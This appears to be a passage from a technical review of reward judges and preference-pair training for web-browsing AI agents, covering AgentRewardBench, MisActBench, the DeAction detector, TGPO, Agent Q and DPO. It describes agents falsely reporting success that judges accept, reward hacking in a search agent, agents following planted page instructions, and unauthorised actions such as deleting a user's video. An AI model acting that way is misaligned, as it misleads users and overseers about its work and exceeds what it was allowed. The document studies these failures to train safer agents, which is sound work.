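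*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four language models at tasks from five web benchmarks, including shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, risked unintended side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second expert relabelled one set of attempts, and the two experts' success labels matched 89.3% of the time.

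The researchers then compared the experts' labels with the results from 12 model judges and from the benchmarks' own fixed rules. For each of these verifiers, precision is the share of the attempts it passed that truly succeeded, and recall is the share of truly successful attempts that it passed.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
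| Qwen2.5-VL, given the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3, given summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest precision of any model judge, at 69.8%, but about three in ten of the attempts it rewarded were still failures. The fixed rules rewarded fewer failures but rejected 44% of the true successes. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge, and 25.6% according to the rules. The rules also ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent there, while the experts ranked it below.

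Many of the model judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have done so, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent found the cereal the user wanted to buy and added it to the cart without buying it, but the judge recorded a purchase.

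The rules tended to fail because they were too literal. One WebArena task was to name the national park nearest to Maine's largest city. The rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence failed.

An agent trained on that rule would learn to answer with the bare name, which does little harm. Missed successes also leave the agent with less to learn from, which is harder to notice. If the rules recognised only 55.9% of successes and passed no failures, an agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts would have a measured success rate of about 11%. The share of groups of eight attempts that earn no reward, and so give no learning signal under GRPO, would rise from 17% to 39%.

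The results on side effects matter more for safety. Lù and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge, to identify attempts with possible side effects. The experts found side effects in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the attempts it flagged, depending on what it was shown of the page. It also missed between 24% and 68% of the real cases. A developer who deducted reward whenever this judge flagged a side effect would mostly penalize harmless attempts. The judge's reports of loops were usually correct, but it missed at least 41% of the loops.

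These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be more accurate. A developer can check a current judge by reading a random sample of the attempts it passes. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share of false passes to within about 10 percentage points.

### When most rewarded attempts are failures

Even a judge that seems accurate can fill the training data with false successes if the agent rarely succeeds. For example, if 5% of an agent's 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, it passes 45 successes and 95 failures.

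- Of the 50 successes, 45 earn a reward.
- Of the 950 failures, 95 earn a reward.

The judge therefore rewards 140 attempts, of which 95 (about 68%) are failures. If the same agent succeeded half the time, the judge would reward 450 successes and 50 failures, so only 10% of the rewards would be false.

The precision figures in AgentRewardBench therefore depend partly on how often its agents succeeded. Suppose 30% of their attempts were true successes, roughly in line with the experts' figures. GPT-4o's precision and recall would then imply that it marked about 15% of failed attempts as successes. If its error rates were the same for an agent that succeeded 5% of the time, about 78% of the attempts it rewarded would be failures.

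The damage depends on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. If they were random, a true success would earn an average reward of 0.9 and a failure only 0.1. Training would be slower and noisier, but it would still favour success.

Suppose the judge's false passes all go to one kind of failure, such as falsely reporting that the address is saved, and the judge passes every such attempt. This behaviour earns a reward of 1 every time, more than a true success earns on average. As it becomes more common, the judge's false-pass rate rises above the original 10%. A test of the judge at the start of training would not reveal this rise. In several examples from Lù and colleagues, a judge accepts an agent's false claim, which suggests that judges do make patterned mistakes.

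### Asking the judge more than once

One way to reduce false passes is unanimous voting, where the judge evaluates each attempt several times and the attempt is rewarded only if every verdict is a pass. If the judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and its verdicts are independent, a success has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing three times, and a failure has a 0.1% chance (0.1³).

| Rule for giving a reward | True successes rewarded (of 50) | Failures rewarded (of 950) | False share of rewards |
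|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| At least two passes out of three | 49 | 27 | 35% |
| Three passes out of three | 36 | 1 | 3% |

Requiring unanimity withholds the reward from about 14 of the agent's 50 successes, instead of 5 under a single verdict. If these attempts share a group with rewarded ones, training treats them as failures and discourages the actions that led to them. Unanimity is probably still worthwhile for a weak agent, because false passes would otherwise outnumber true ones. For an agent that succeeds half the time, it would remove nearly all of the 50 false rewards but withhold 135 deserved ones, compared with 50 under a single verdict.

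In practice the verdicts will not be independent. If an agent falsely claims to have saved the form, all three verdicts may rest on that claim. Suppose the judge always passes the same 5% of failures, and passes enough of the others at random to bring the total to 10%. Requiring a unanimous vote would remove almost all of the random errors but none of the consistent ones. The judge would still reward about 48 failures and 36 successes, so 57% of the rewards would go to failures.

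Giving each vote different evidence may help. For example, one judge could see only the last screenshot, without the agent's reasoning, while a program checks the website's stored data. More evidence may not make a single judge more precise. In tests by Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with only the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also received the page as text.

### Rewards with several parts

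Developers sometimes add rewards for good conduct to the reward for success. Verma did this with a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a fixed index of Wikipedia. The experiments were small runs by one practitioner, on one or a few GPUs and without a browser, and they measured success and search habits rather than safety.

When rewarded only for correct answers, the agent sent far more queries than it needed, many of them nearly identical, and its accuracy did not improve. Verma calls this tool-call spamming. Extra searches occasionally help, and this reward doesn't penalize them, so training does little to discourage them. The run later collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. A separate run that removed only the search penalty might have isolated the cause, but Verma paused it at about step 250.

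Verma's fuller reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 measures how much the wording of the answer overlaps with that of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The other terms penalise the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The developer chooses the weights, w.

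Because this reward is a sum, the agent can earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties even with a wrong answer. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88%, but the share of test questions the agent answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302, training collapsed as the outputs grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the cause.

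Verma attributes the decline to an agent that searched a lot and produced answers that looked well supported. The logs fit only part of this description, because the agent made about one query per question at step 1,000. The formula would encourage this, since each search lowers the reward. An agent could score well by searching once and repeating some of the retrieved text, whether or not it answered the question.

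The fall in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions from each dataset. Two later evaluations of the project's best model, with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference larger than the 6.9-point fall attributed to reward hacking. Verma has not been able to reconcile the two results. The renewed collapse at step 1,416 is stronger evidence of a problem, though it doesn't prove which part of the reward was responsible.

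### Paying for good conduct only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to multiply the secondary terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding reward − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 when F1 is 0 to 0.73 when F1 is 1. The gate is therefore fully closed for an answer with no overlap and opens gradually as the answer improves.

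For example, suppose one attempt gives a partly correct answer (F1 = 0.3) after a clumsy search, and its secondary terms total −0.1. Another attempt at the same question gives a wrong answer (F1 = 0) in a well-supported style, and its secondary terms total +0.4. If the reward is the plain sum of F1 and the secondary terms, the partly correct attempt earns 0.2 and the wrong one earns 0.4, so training favours the wrong one. With the gate, the partly correct attempt earns 0.28 and the wrong one earns 0.

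For a web agent with a success reward of 1 or 0, a gate would give extra reward only to successful attempts. Cleaner successes would then receive a higher reward than the others, so GRPO could train the agent to drop pointless steps even when every attempt in a group succeeds.

Verma's comparisons provide moderate evidence that the gate helps. Training without it did not collapse, but the agent performed worse. Replacing the gate with a constant gave the worst performance of the four altered versions. Verma concludes that the gate improves what the agent learns but is not needed to prevent collapse. The best results also relied on a separate method for keeping the model's output varied, so they were not due to the gate alone.

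The gate cannot help an agent that almost never succeeds, because it stays closed on nearly every attempt. Verma suggests starting such an agent with imitation, easier tasks or partial credit. The gate also depends on an accurate verdict. If a judge wrongly passes an attempt, the gate opens and the agent receives the reward for good conduct on top of the reward for success.

Penalties inside the gate don't apply to failed attempts, which earn 0. If the penalties total more than about 1.37, a fully correct answer earns less than zero, and the agent does better by giving a wrong one. Exempting failed attempts may be acceptable for wasted searches, but not for unauthorised changes. An agent that deletes the user's old address and then fails to save the new one would receive a reward of 0, the same as an agent that failed without changing anything. A penalty for unauthorised changes therefore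 has to stay outside the gate, and the developer needs a more reliable way to detect those changes than GPT-4o mini's side-effect verdicts.

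## Labelling bad actions and building preference pairs

A preference pair does not need a numerical reward, but a person or program still has to decide which of two actions was worse. Developers usually start from recorded attempts and label individual steps as good or bad. They then look for a good and a bad action in the same situation, and save the situation and both actions as one training example.

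The evidence on labelling concerns safety and comes mostly from agents that operate a whole computer, while the evidence on building preference pairs concerns task success and comes from web-browsing agents.

### What counts as a bad action

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

- The agent takes it to serve the user's instruction, rather than an instruction that someone has planted on a page.
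- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- A reasonable observer could see it as contributing to the user's task, directly or indirectly.

An action that fails any of these is misaligned. An aligned action can still be clumsy or unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt to help. Opening the wrong menu while looking for the address form is therefore aligned. Copying the new address to the billing record is misaligned because the user did not authorise it.

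Ning and colleagues used this definition to build MisActBench, a set of 558 recorded attempts at tasks on websites and desktop software. Three annotators independently labelled each of its 2,264 steps, and the majority label was used. This gave 1,000 misaligned steps, of which 562 followed a planted instruction, 210 caused unintended harm and 228 had nothing to do with the task. The annotators' agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly about how serious a harm was.

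The definition suits overreach better than degenerate actions. Under the guidelines, waiting or clicking on a blank area was generally not misaligned, and annotators were to choose "aligned" when in doubt. Another annotator had already removed many such steps. If an agent clicked a dead "Save" button six times, every click could therefore be labelled "aligned". A premature "done" is also hard to label, since it may be an honest mistake about whether the task is finished. A developer who wants to suppress these habits needs to label them separately, for example with a rule that flags repeated actions on an unchanged page.

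### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | High, especially for single steps | They disagree about borderline harms |
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | They catch only faults that someone anticipated |
| Model judge | About one cent a step | Most of its flags can be wrong when bad actions are rare |
| Task outcome | Nothing beyond the verifier | It blames good steps in failed attempts |
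| Tree search | Many extra attempts from the same page | It needs a site where the agent can safely retry |

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that human labels for single steps often cost more than ten times as much as labels for whole attempts. A model judge is much cheaper. Ning and colleagues' detector costs about $0.011 a step, or about $1,070 for 100,000 steps. Using a smaller model for the simpler parts of the work cut the cost by 65% with almost no loss of accuracy.

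Tree search tries several actions from the same page, continues from each, and labels each action by how often its continuations succeed. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers this impractical on live websites, which a developer cannot reset at will. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method, CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed attempt to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

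### When bad actions are rare

DeAction, a detector by Ning and colleagues, examines each action before the agent carries it out. A quick check approves actions that the task clearly requires. For any other action, a language model looks for planted instructions, identifies what the action does, predicts the result and compares it with what the user wanted.

The best version of the detector caught 76.8% of the misaligned steps in MisActBench, and 89.9% of the steps it flagged were truly misaligned. But 44% of the steps in MisActBench are misaligned, because the researchers deliberately collected bad ones. These figures imply that the detector caught 768 of the 1,000 misaligned steps and wrongly flagged about 86 of the 1,264 good ones, or 6.8%.

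Suppose only 2% of the steps in a developer's recordings are bad, and the detector's error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 steps:

- Of the 200 bad steps, it flags about 154.
- Of the 9,800 good steps, it flags about 669.

Only about 19% of the 823 flagged steps are then truly bad.

The error rates may change, but results from live runs suggest the problem is real. A version of DeAction built on a faster model flagged 15.9% of steps on ordinary desktop tasks that contained no attacks. On MisActBench, this version caught 86% of the bad steps. If it caught the same share on the desktop tasks, and 2% of the steps there were bad, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

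Automatically using every flagged action as the rejected half of a pair would therefore mostly train the agent to avoid acceptable actions. Some of DeAction's mistakes also follow a pattern. In one case, it flagged an agent for closing a file window that the task did not need, because its criterion for relevance was too narrow. A web agent trained on such labels might learn not to leave a wrong page.

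One remedy is for people to review the flagged steps. They would read 823 steps instead of 10,000 and find 154 of the 200 bad ones. Another is to choose recordings in which bad actions are more common, such as attempts at tasks where the agent is known to misbehave. If 20% of the steps were bad, about 74% of the flags would be correct.

Reviewing only the steps that DeAction flags would miss some kinds of fault more than others. DeAction caught 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions, but 74% of those that caused unintended harm and 68% of the irrelevant ones. A developer also could not rely on it to sort examples by fault, because only 41% of the misaligned actions it classified as unintended harm belonged in that category.

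### Pairing whole attempts

The simplest preference pairs don't require labels on individual steps. The developer takes two attempts at the same task and marks the successful one as chosen and the failed one as rejected. Training then raises the probability of everything in the chosen attempt relative to everything in the rejected one.

Pairing a whole successful attempt with a whole failed one has the same credit-assignment problem as giving every step the same reward. Training on the pair discourages correct typing in the failed attempt along with the premature "done", and encourages a pointless scroll in the successful one. If the two attempts begin with identical steps, the effects on those steps cancel out, but the effects on later steps do not.

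Chen and colleagues measured how often outcome labels count the same action in the same state as correct in one attempt and incorrect in another. The conflict rate was 38.71% in their recordings for Online-Mind2Web and 26.95% in those for C-WebShop, their own set of 50 shopping tasks on the Chinese site Taobao.

Whole-attempt pairs can still help. *Agent Q* (2024), an early study of preference learning for web agents, used them to raise a model's success rate on WebShop from 28.6% to 40.6%. However, the trained agent almost always chose from the first page of search results. *Agent Q* concluded that the agent could not fully learn from outcomes alone which steps deserved credit.

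Developers can also combine the two kinds of pair. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to use a stored skill, a different problem from web browsing. It pairs successful attempts with failed ones, and adds local pairs by forcing the agent to use the skill in one branch and skip it in another. The local pairs train the agent on only the first few turns after the fork, so they put less weight on later events.

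### Pairing two actions from the same page

Verma builds pairs from the verdicts of a guardrail, a checker that marks every step PASS or FAIL. The record of each step includes the page's address, the user's goal and a hash of the DOM, which is a short code computed from the page's contents. The recipe has three steps:

1. Group all the steps that share the same page address, DOM hash and goal.
2. Within each group, separate the actions that passed from those that failed.
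3. Pair every passing action with every failing one, with the passing action as chosen.

In Verma's example, the goal calls for a priority of "High". One attempt sets the field to "High" and passes, while another sets it to "Low" and fails. The resulting pair covers only that choice, so training on it does not penalize the steps that led to the page.

The basic design is sound, but a developer would need to change some details. The grouping does not account for what the agent has already done. If "Save" does not respond, the page stays the same, so the first click and the sixth fall into the same group. The guardrail may pass the first and fail the sixth. The recipe then pairs "click Save" with "click Save", which teaches the agent nothing about repetition. To label loops, the developer has to include recent actions in both the grouping and the saved situation.

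An exact hash can also be too strict. A changed advertisement or a clock on the page may change the hash, so steps that should be paired are not. The recipe pairs every pass with every failure, so a page with ten passes and five failures produces 50 pairs, while a page with one of each produces only one. Without a limit per page, a few common pages could dominate the training data.

The recorded attempts in Verma's pipeline come from Anthropic's model Claude, but the model being trained is a smaller Qwen model, which may tend to fail in different ways.

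### Merging equivalent pages

TGPO (tree-guided preference optimization) matches states more flexibly. Chen and colleagues collect several attempts at the same task and merge them into a tree. They merge two states if the page addresses match, ignoring unimportant parameters, and either the screenshots have identical hashes or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. Where attempts branch from a merged state, they can compare the actions.

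They rank the actions by a process reward, meaning a reward for each step:

R = effective action + valid format − repeated state + α × progress

The first two terms are 1 or 0. The third subtracts 1 if the action returns the agent to a state it has already visited. Progress is the minimum number of steps the task requires, divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest still needed. Chen and colleagues set α between 2 and 5.

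Suppose the shortest way to change the address takes five steps, and the agent has used three steps to fill in the form. With α = 3, clicking "Save" scores 1 + 1 + 3 × 5/5 = 5. Clicking "Edit" again, which does nothing, scores 0 + 1 − 1 + 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. The preference pair therefore has "Save" as the chosen action and "Edit" as the rejected one.

The reward is higher for shorter routes and doesn't depend on what the user authorised. Suppose the form has a pre-ticked box that copies the new address to the billing record. A careful agent would untick it before saving, but the extra step reduces the reward to 1 + 1 + 3 × 5/6 = 4.5. Saving at once earns 5, so training on this pair would teach the agent to leave the box ticked, unless the success check also covers the billing record.

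Chen and colleagues trained one model on each set of tasks. They compared TGPO with ordinary DPO and with KTO, which learns from single actions labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web success | Redundant steps | C-WebShop success | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 3.31 | 36.7% | 4.95 |
| Imitation | 31.8% | 2.76 | 70.3% | 1.26 |
| KTO, outcome labels | 27.1% | 2.90 | 72.9% | 1.40 |
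| KTO, tree labels | 34.4% | 2.42 | 77.6% | 1.08 |
| DPO, tree labels | 34.0% | 2.88 | 72.1% | 1.41 |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 2.52 | 78.6% | 0.97 |

Verma cites TGPO for the claim that pairing whole attempts lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. In the paper, TGPO scores 6.5 points higher than DPO on C-WebShop, but both methods used step-level labels from the tree. The gap therefore shows the benefit of what TGPO adds to ordinary DPO, not the effect of pairing whole attempts.

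Comparing the two versions of KTO gives a better estimate of how much step-level labels help. Switching from outcome labels to tree labels raised success by 7.3 points on Online-Mind2Web and 4.7 points on C-WebShop. This supports Verma's advice, although KTO does not use pairs, and the C-WebShop gain is only about two of the 50 tasks.

The results for redundant steps are less encouraging. Ordinary DPO, even with tree labels, left slightly more of them than imitation alone did on both sets of tasks. On C-WebShop, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from imitation.

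TGPO's main addition to DPO is a weight for each pair, equal to the difference between the two rewards divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards at that state. Chen and colleagues intend this to concentrate training on the most important decisions. But when a state has only two actions, the standard deviation is always the same fraction of the difference, so every such pair gets the same weight, however important the choice is. The weights can vary only at states with three or more actions.

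### Pairs from tree search and a critic

*Agent Q* used tree search to generate its own branches. From a given page, the model proposes several actions. The search picks one, favouring actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and continues the attempt to the end. It then adds the final reward to the total of every action in the attempt. An action's estimated value is its total divided by the number of times it was taken. If six of ten attempts that pass through "Save" succeed, the value of "Save" is about 0.6.

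These estimates are unreliable when an action has had only a few attempts, so a second model acts as a critic and ranks the proposed actions by how useful they look. The final score combines the two:

score = α × search value + (1 − α) × critic's score

The developers compared each pair of actions at a page and formed a preference pair when the better action scored above a threshold. The critic was especially useful for catching small slips. For example, the agent would sometimes click the wrong element when trying to select a date, then recover and complete the booking. The mistake barely lowered the search value, but the critic easily marked it as bad.

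*Agent Q* tested this on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, where GPT-4V judged success. The original model succeeded in 18.6% of attempts, and imitation raised this to 67%. Pairs from search alone raised it to 75.2%, and adding the critic brought it to 81.7%. Imitation accounts for about 48 of the 63 points gained, and the pairs for about 15. On WebShop, pairs from search gave 42.0% to 42.4%, little better than the 40.6% from whole-attempt pairs.

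To succeed on OpenTable, an agent had to click the button that completes a reservation. A search that repeats such actions on a live site can have real consequences. *Agent Q* warns that agents with unrestricted access to the web and personal details pose security and privacy risks.

A search tree can also be used to train an agent without building explicit preference pairs. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, under a simplifying assumption, applying GRPO to the branches within a tree produces updates of the same form as step-level DPO, apart from a weight.

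### Sampling or inventing the rejected action

A developer with good demonstrations but few failures can get the rejected action in each preference pair from the agent itself. For each step of an expert's recording, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) has the model in training propose four actions for the same state. It discards any that software cannot parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action, then pairs one of the remaining actions with the expert's. If none remain, it skips the step for that round. The rejected actions are therefore mistakes that the current model is likely to make.

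An action that differs from the expert's may not be a mistake. The expert may open the address form by clicking "Edit", while the agent loads the form's URL directly. Both work, but the agent's choice would become the rejected action.

Peng and colleagues measured this problem in training data for process reward models, which evaluate proposed actions step by step. They checked 100 pairs from WebArbiter, an earlier dataset that took its rejected actions from several models. In 30 of them, the rejected action was a valid alternative. Many of WebArbiter's pairs were also too easy. Only 24% had two actions of the same type that both used elements actually on the page. A reward model trained on the rest could learn to reject impossible actions without learning which possible action was better.

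One dataset uses synthetic rejected actions. Records of 854 successful attempts on 50 websites were used to map each site's clickable elements and the order in which people used them. Six rules then select a plausible but wrong element, such as one with a similar name, a button the agent should press only later, or an element the agent has already used. This raised the share of well-matched pairs to 75%, although training a policy on very similar pairs can make it worse.

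A check of 100 of the new pairs found 12 valid actions marked as bad. A strong model had already screened the 10,000 pairs and removed the 179 whose labels it disagreed with in all five trials. If 12% of the remaining pairs are wrong, that leaves nearly 1,200, so the screening probably caught only a small share of the wrong pairs.

The dataset was still good enough to train a useful judge. When the judge chose among five actions proposed by GPT-4o at each step, average task success on WebArena-Lite rose from 31.9% to 46.1%, though it fell from 56% to 41% on the software-development site. Peng and colleagues did not train an agent directly on the pairs.

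The data also contain little about repetition, with only 252 of the 9,821 pairs (2.6%) coming from the two rules about repeating an action or going round in a circle. No pair in the data has a final response as the rejected action, so the judge gets no examples of a false claim of success marked as bad.

### Three pairs for the address task

A developer who wants to suppress particular faults can write preference pairs for those faults or select pairs from recordings. Each pair needs the page, the user's request and enough of the agent's history to show why one action is better.

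| Fault | Situation | Chosen action | Rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | The agent has clicked "Save" twice and waited, and the page has not changed | Reload the account page to see which address is stored | Click "Save" again |
| False claim of success | After "Save", the form marks the postcode as invalid | Correct the postcode | Call "done" and report that the address is updated |
| Unconfirmed submission | The page warns that saving will also redirect an order already on its way, which the user has not mentioned | Ask the user whether to redirect the order | Click "Confirm" |

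A simple rule can label the loop by checking only for a repeated action and an unchanged page. The developer should add a pair from when the agent first reaches the completed form, with "click Save" as the chosen action, so that the agent does not learn to avoid the button altogether.

The false claim can be labelled from the website's stored data, which still contain the old address when the agent reports success. If the server is down and no action can save the new address, the chosen response should be a "done" with an honest report of the failure. The chosen and rejected responses then differ only in what the agent tells the user.

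The unconfirmed submission is the hardest to label automatically, because a person has to decide which consequences need the user's consent, or write a rule that lists them. This pair also needs a counterpart in which the user has already agreed to redirect the order, so "Confirm" is the chosen action and asking again is the rejected one. Without this counterpart, the agent may learn to stop and ask every time.

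### Bad actions that never reach the data

Pairs built from recordings can cover only recorded actions. Verma's recipe needs both a pass and a failure on the same page, so if every attempt makes the same mistake there, it has no chosen action and produces no pair. Recordings may also miss harmful actions that are rare. For example, an agent that deletes the old address once in every thousand visits to the address book has only an 18% chance of doing so in 200 visits.

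Sampling from the agent has the same limit. With four proposals, *Agentic-DPO* has a 34% chance of drawing an action whose probability is 10%, but only a 4% chance if the probability is 1%. Repeated rounds raise these chances. *Agentic-DPO* also discards actions that software cannot read, so malformed actions never become rejected examples.

Ning and colleagues ran into this shortage when they built MisActBench. In runs collected from existing tests, they found only 158 misaligned actions that agents took without any attack, and about a sixth of those were harmful, so they deliberately created more. A language model took a successful attempt, chose one of 13 templates, such as deleting a file, and picked a point where the agent could plausibly go wrong. An agent then carried out the harmful action as a separate task, and the researchers inserted its steps into the original attempt, replayed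 the result and checked it by hand. In one example, the user wants the subtitles extracted from a video, and the agent extracts them but then deletes the video to tidy up.

A developer could use the same method on a copy of the shop, for instance by having the agent delete the old address after saving the new one. The inserted faults seem fairly realistic, since DeAction caught 72.5% of the misaligned actions in the constructed attempts and 66.5% of those that arose naturally. But somebody has to think of each template, and a developer who had never imagined an agent using its browser as a calculator would not have written one for that.

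## Training the agent on preference pairs

A developer can train an agent on preference pairs in two ways. The first is to fit a reward model, a second network that scores actions, to the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to choose actions that score highly. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the agent on the pairs directly. Both methods use the same formula to relate scores to preferences, and both limit how far the agent moves from the reference policy.

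The evidence on web tasks comes from a simulated shop, saved copies of web pages and a few live sites. Nearly all of it is about task success rather than safety.

### Fitting a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each option has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one option to the other. For two actions on the same page with scores r₁ and r₂,

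P(action 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, a property that DPO relies on.

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the agent after imitation training, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to reduce

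loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen action scores well above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise its average score minus a KL penalty, which is β times the divergence from the reference policy. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the agent near the kinds of response that the reward model can score accurately, and also keeps its output varied.

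A reward model can score actions that appear in no pair, so the agent can practise on new pages. But the scores for those actions may be wrong. For example, if no pair involved deleting an address, the model might give that action a high score, and reinforcement learning would then make the agent do it more often.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preference pairs without a reward model. Let x be the user's request together with the page and the history, and let y be the agent's response. The derivation has four steps.

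1. The aim is the same as before, to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the agent's policy and π_ref is the reference policy.
2. The policy that does this best is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It takes the reference probabilities, raises those of high-scoring responses, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice.
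3. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores. Both responses have the same x, so the term β log Z(x) cancels.

Replacing the unknown best policy π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

In the second step, if one action scores 1 point higher than another, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing it over the other by exp(1/β). That is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 7 when β is 0.5. The smaller β is, the more the preferences override the reference policy.

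Each pair also has a weight during training that depends on how well the policy separates the two actions. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the chosen action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarised forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO with a reward model. This shows that DPO can match PPO on single responses, but not that it can do so on web tasks, where one action can affect later pages.

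### One pair on the address page

Take the pair for an unconfirmed submission, in which saving the new address would also redirect an order already on its way. The probabilities before and after training are:

| Action | Reference policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Submit now (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Delete the saved address | 0.05 | 0.05 |
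| Everything else | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5 = 0.693. After training, with β = 0.1:

- The chosen action's log ratio is ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.511.
- The rejected action's log ratio is ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.792.
- The difference is 0.511 − (−1.792) = 2.303.
- Multiplying by β gives 0.230.
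- The logistic function gives σ(0.230) = 0.557.
- The loss is −ln 0.557 = 0.585.

The agent now submits without asking one-sixth as often as before, but the loss has fallen by only 16%. The pair's weight is still 0.443, so its influence on training is nearly as strong as it was at the start. With β = 0.5, the same probabilities would give a loss of 0.275 and a weight of 0.240, so the pair's influence would fade much sooner.

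The calculation never uses the last two rows of the table, so a policy that deletes the address far more often could have the same loss.

### From one response to a whole attempt

The derivation works for two actions on the same page with the same history, because they share Z(x). The score then has to reflect everything that follows from the action, not only its immediate effect.

Two whole attempts are harder to compare, because they pass through different pages once their actions differ. Shi, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) that applying the derivation at every step gives each page its own normalizing term Z. A five-step success and a nine-step failure then contain different sets of these terms, so they do not cancel.

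Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, avoid this by treating the whole attempt as one long response to the user's request. Both attempts start from the same request, so they share one Z, which cancels. The log probability of an attempt is the sum of the log probabilities of the agent's actions and does not include the text of the pages. They call their method exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO).

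Treating an attempt as one response is exact if the website always reacts the same way to the same actions. On a live site, an attempt may succeed because an item happened to be in stock. The formula for the best policy would then also make the page showing the item in stock more likely, which the agent cannot do. ETO is therefore an approximation on sites that change, though a reasonable one when luck has little effect on the outcome.

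Shi and colleagues change the constraint instead. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), compares how often the two policies reach each page and take each action there. These frequencies add up to 1 across all pages together, so there is a single Z for the whole task. Z would still appear more times in a longer attempt, so they also divide each attempt's total by a measure of its length. They acknowledge that the resulting optimum may be one that no agent can reach, so DMPO is also an approximation.

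The resulting loss looks like DPO summed over steps, with a weight on each step:

weight of step t = γ^t × (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here T is the number of steps, t counts from 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. For a five-step attempt with γ = 0.9, the weights are 1.00, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. This weighting suits tasks where early choices matter most, but it is poorly suited to correcting a premature "done" or an unconfirmed submission, because these faults come at the end, where the weight is lowest.

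Other variants divide attempts differently. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), SDPO trains on key segments of an interaction, and HPL groups actions that belong together. Either could in principle focus training on the part of an attempt that contains the fault.

### Results on a simulated shop

Song and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model, to imitate expert attempts on WebShop. The agent then tried each of the 1,938 training tasks once. Whenever its reward differed from the expert's, they paired the two attempts and marked the one with the higher reward as chosen. Shi and colleagues used the same model and the same 200 test tasks. They noticed that the imitation-trained agent often repeated actions or wrote meaningless words, so they ran one test with attempts with these errors as the rejected examples and another with those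 attempts removed.

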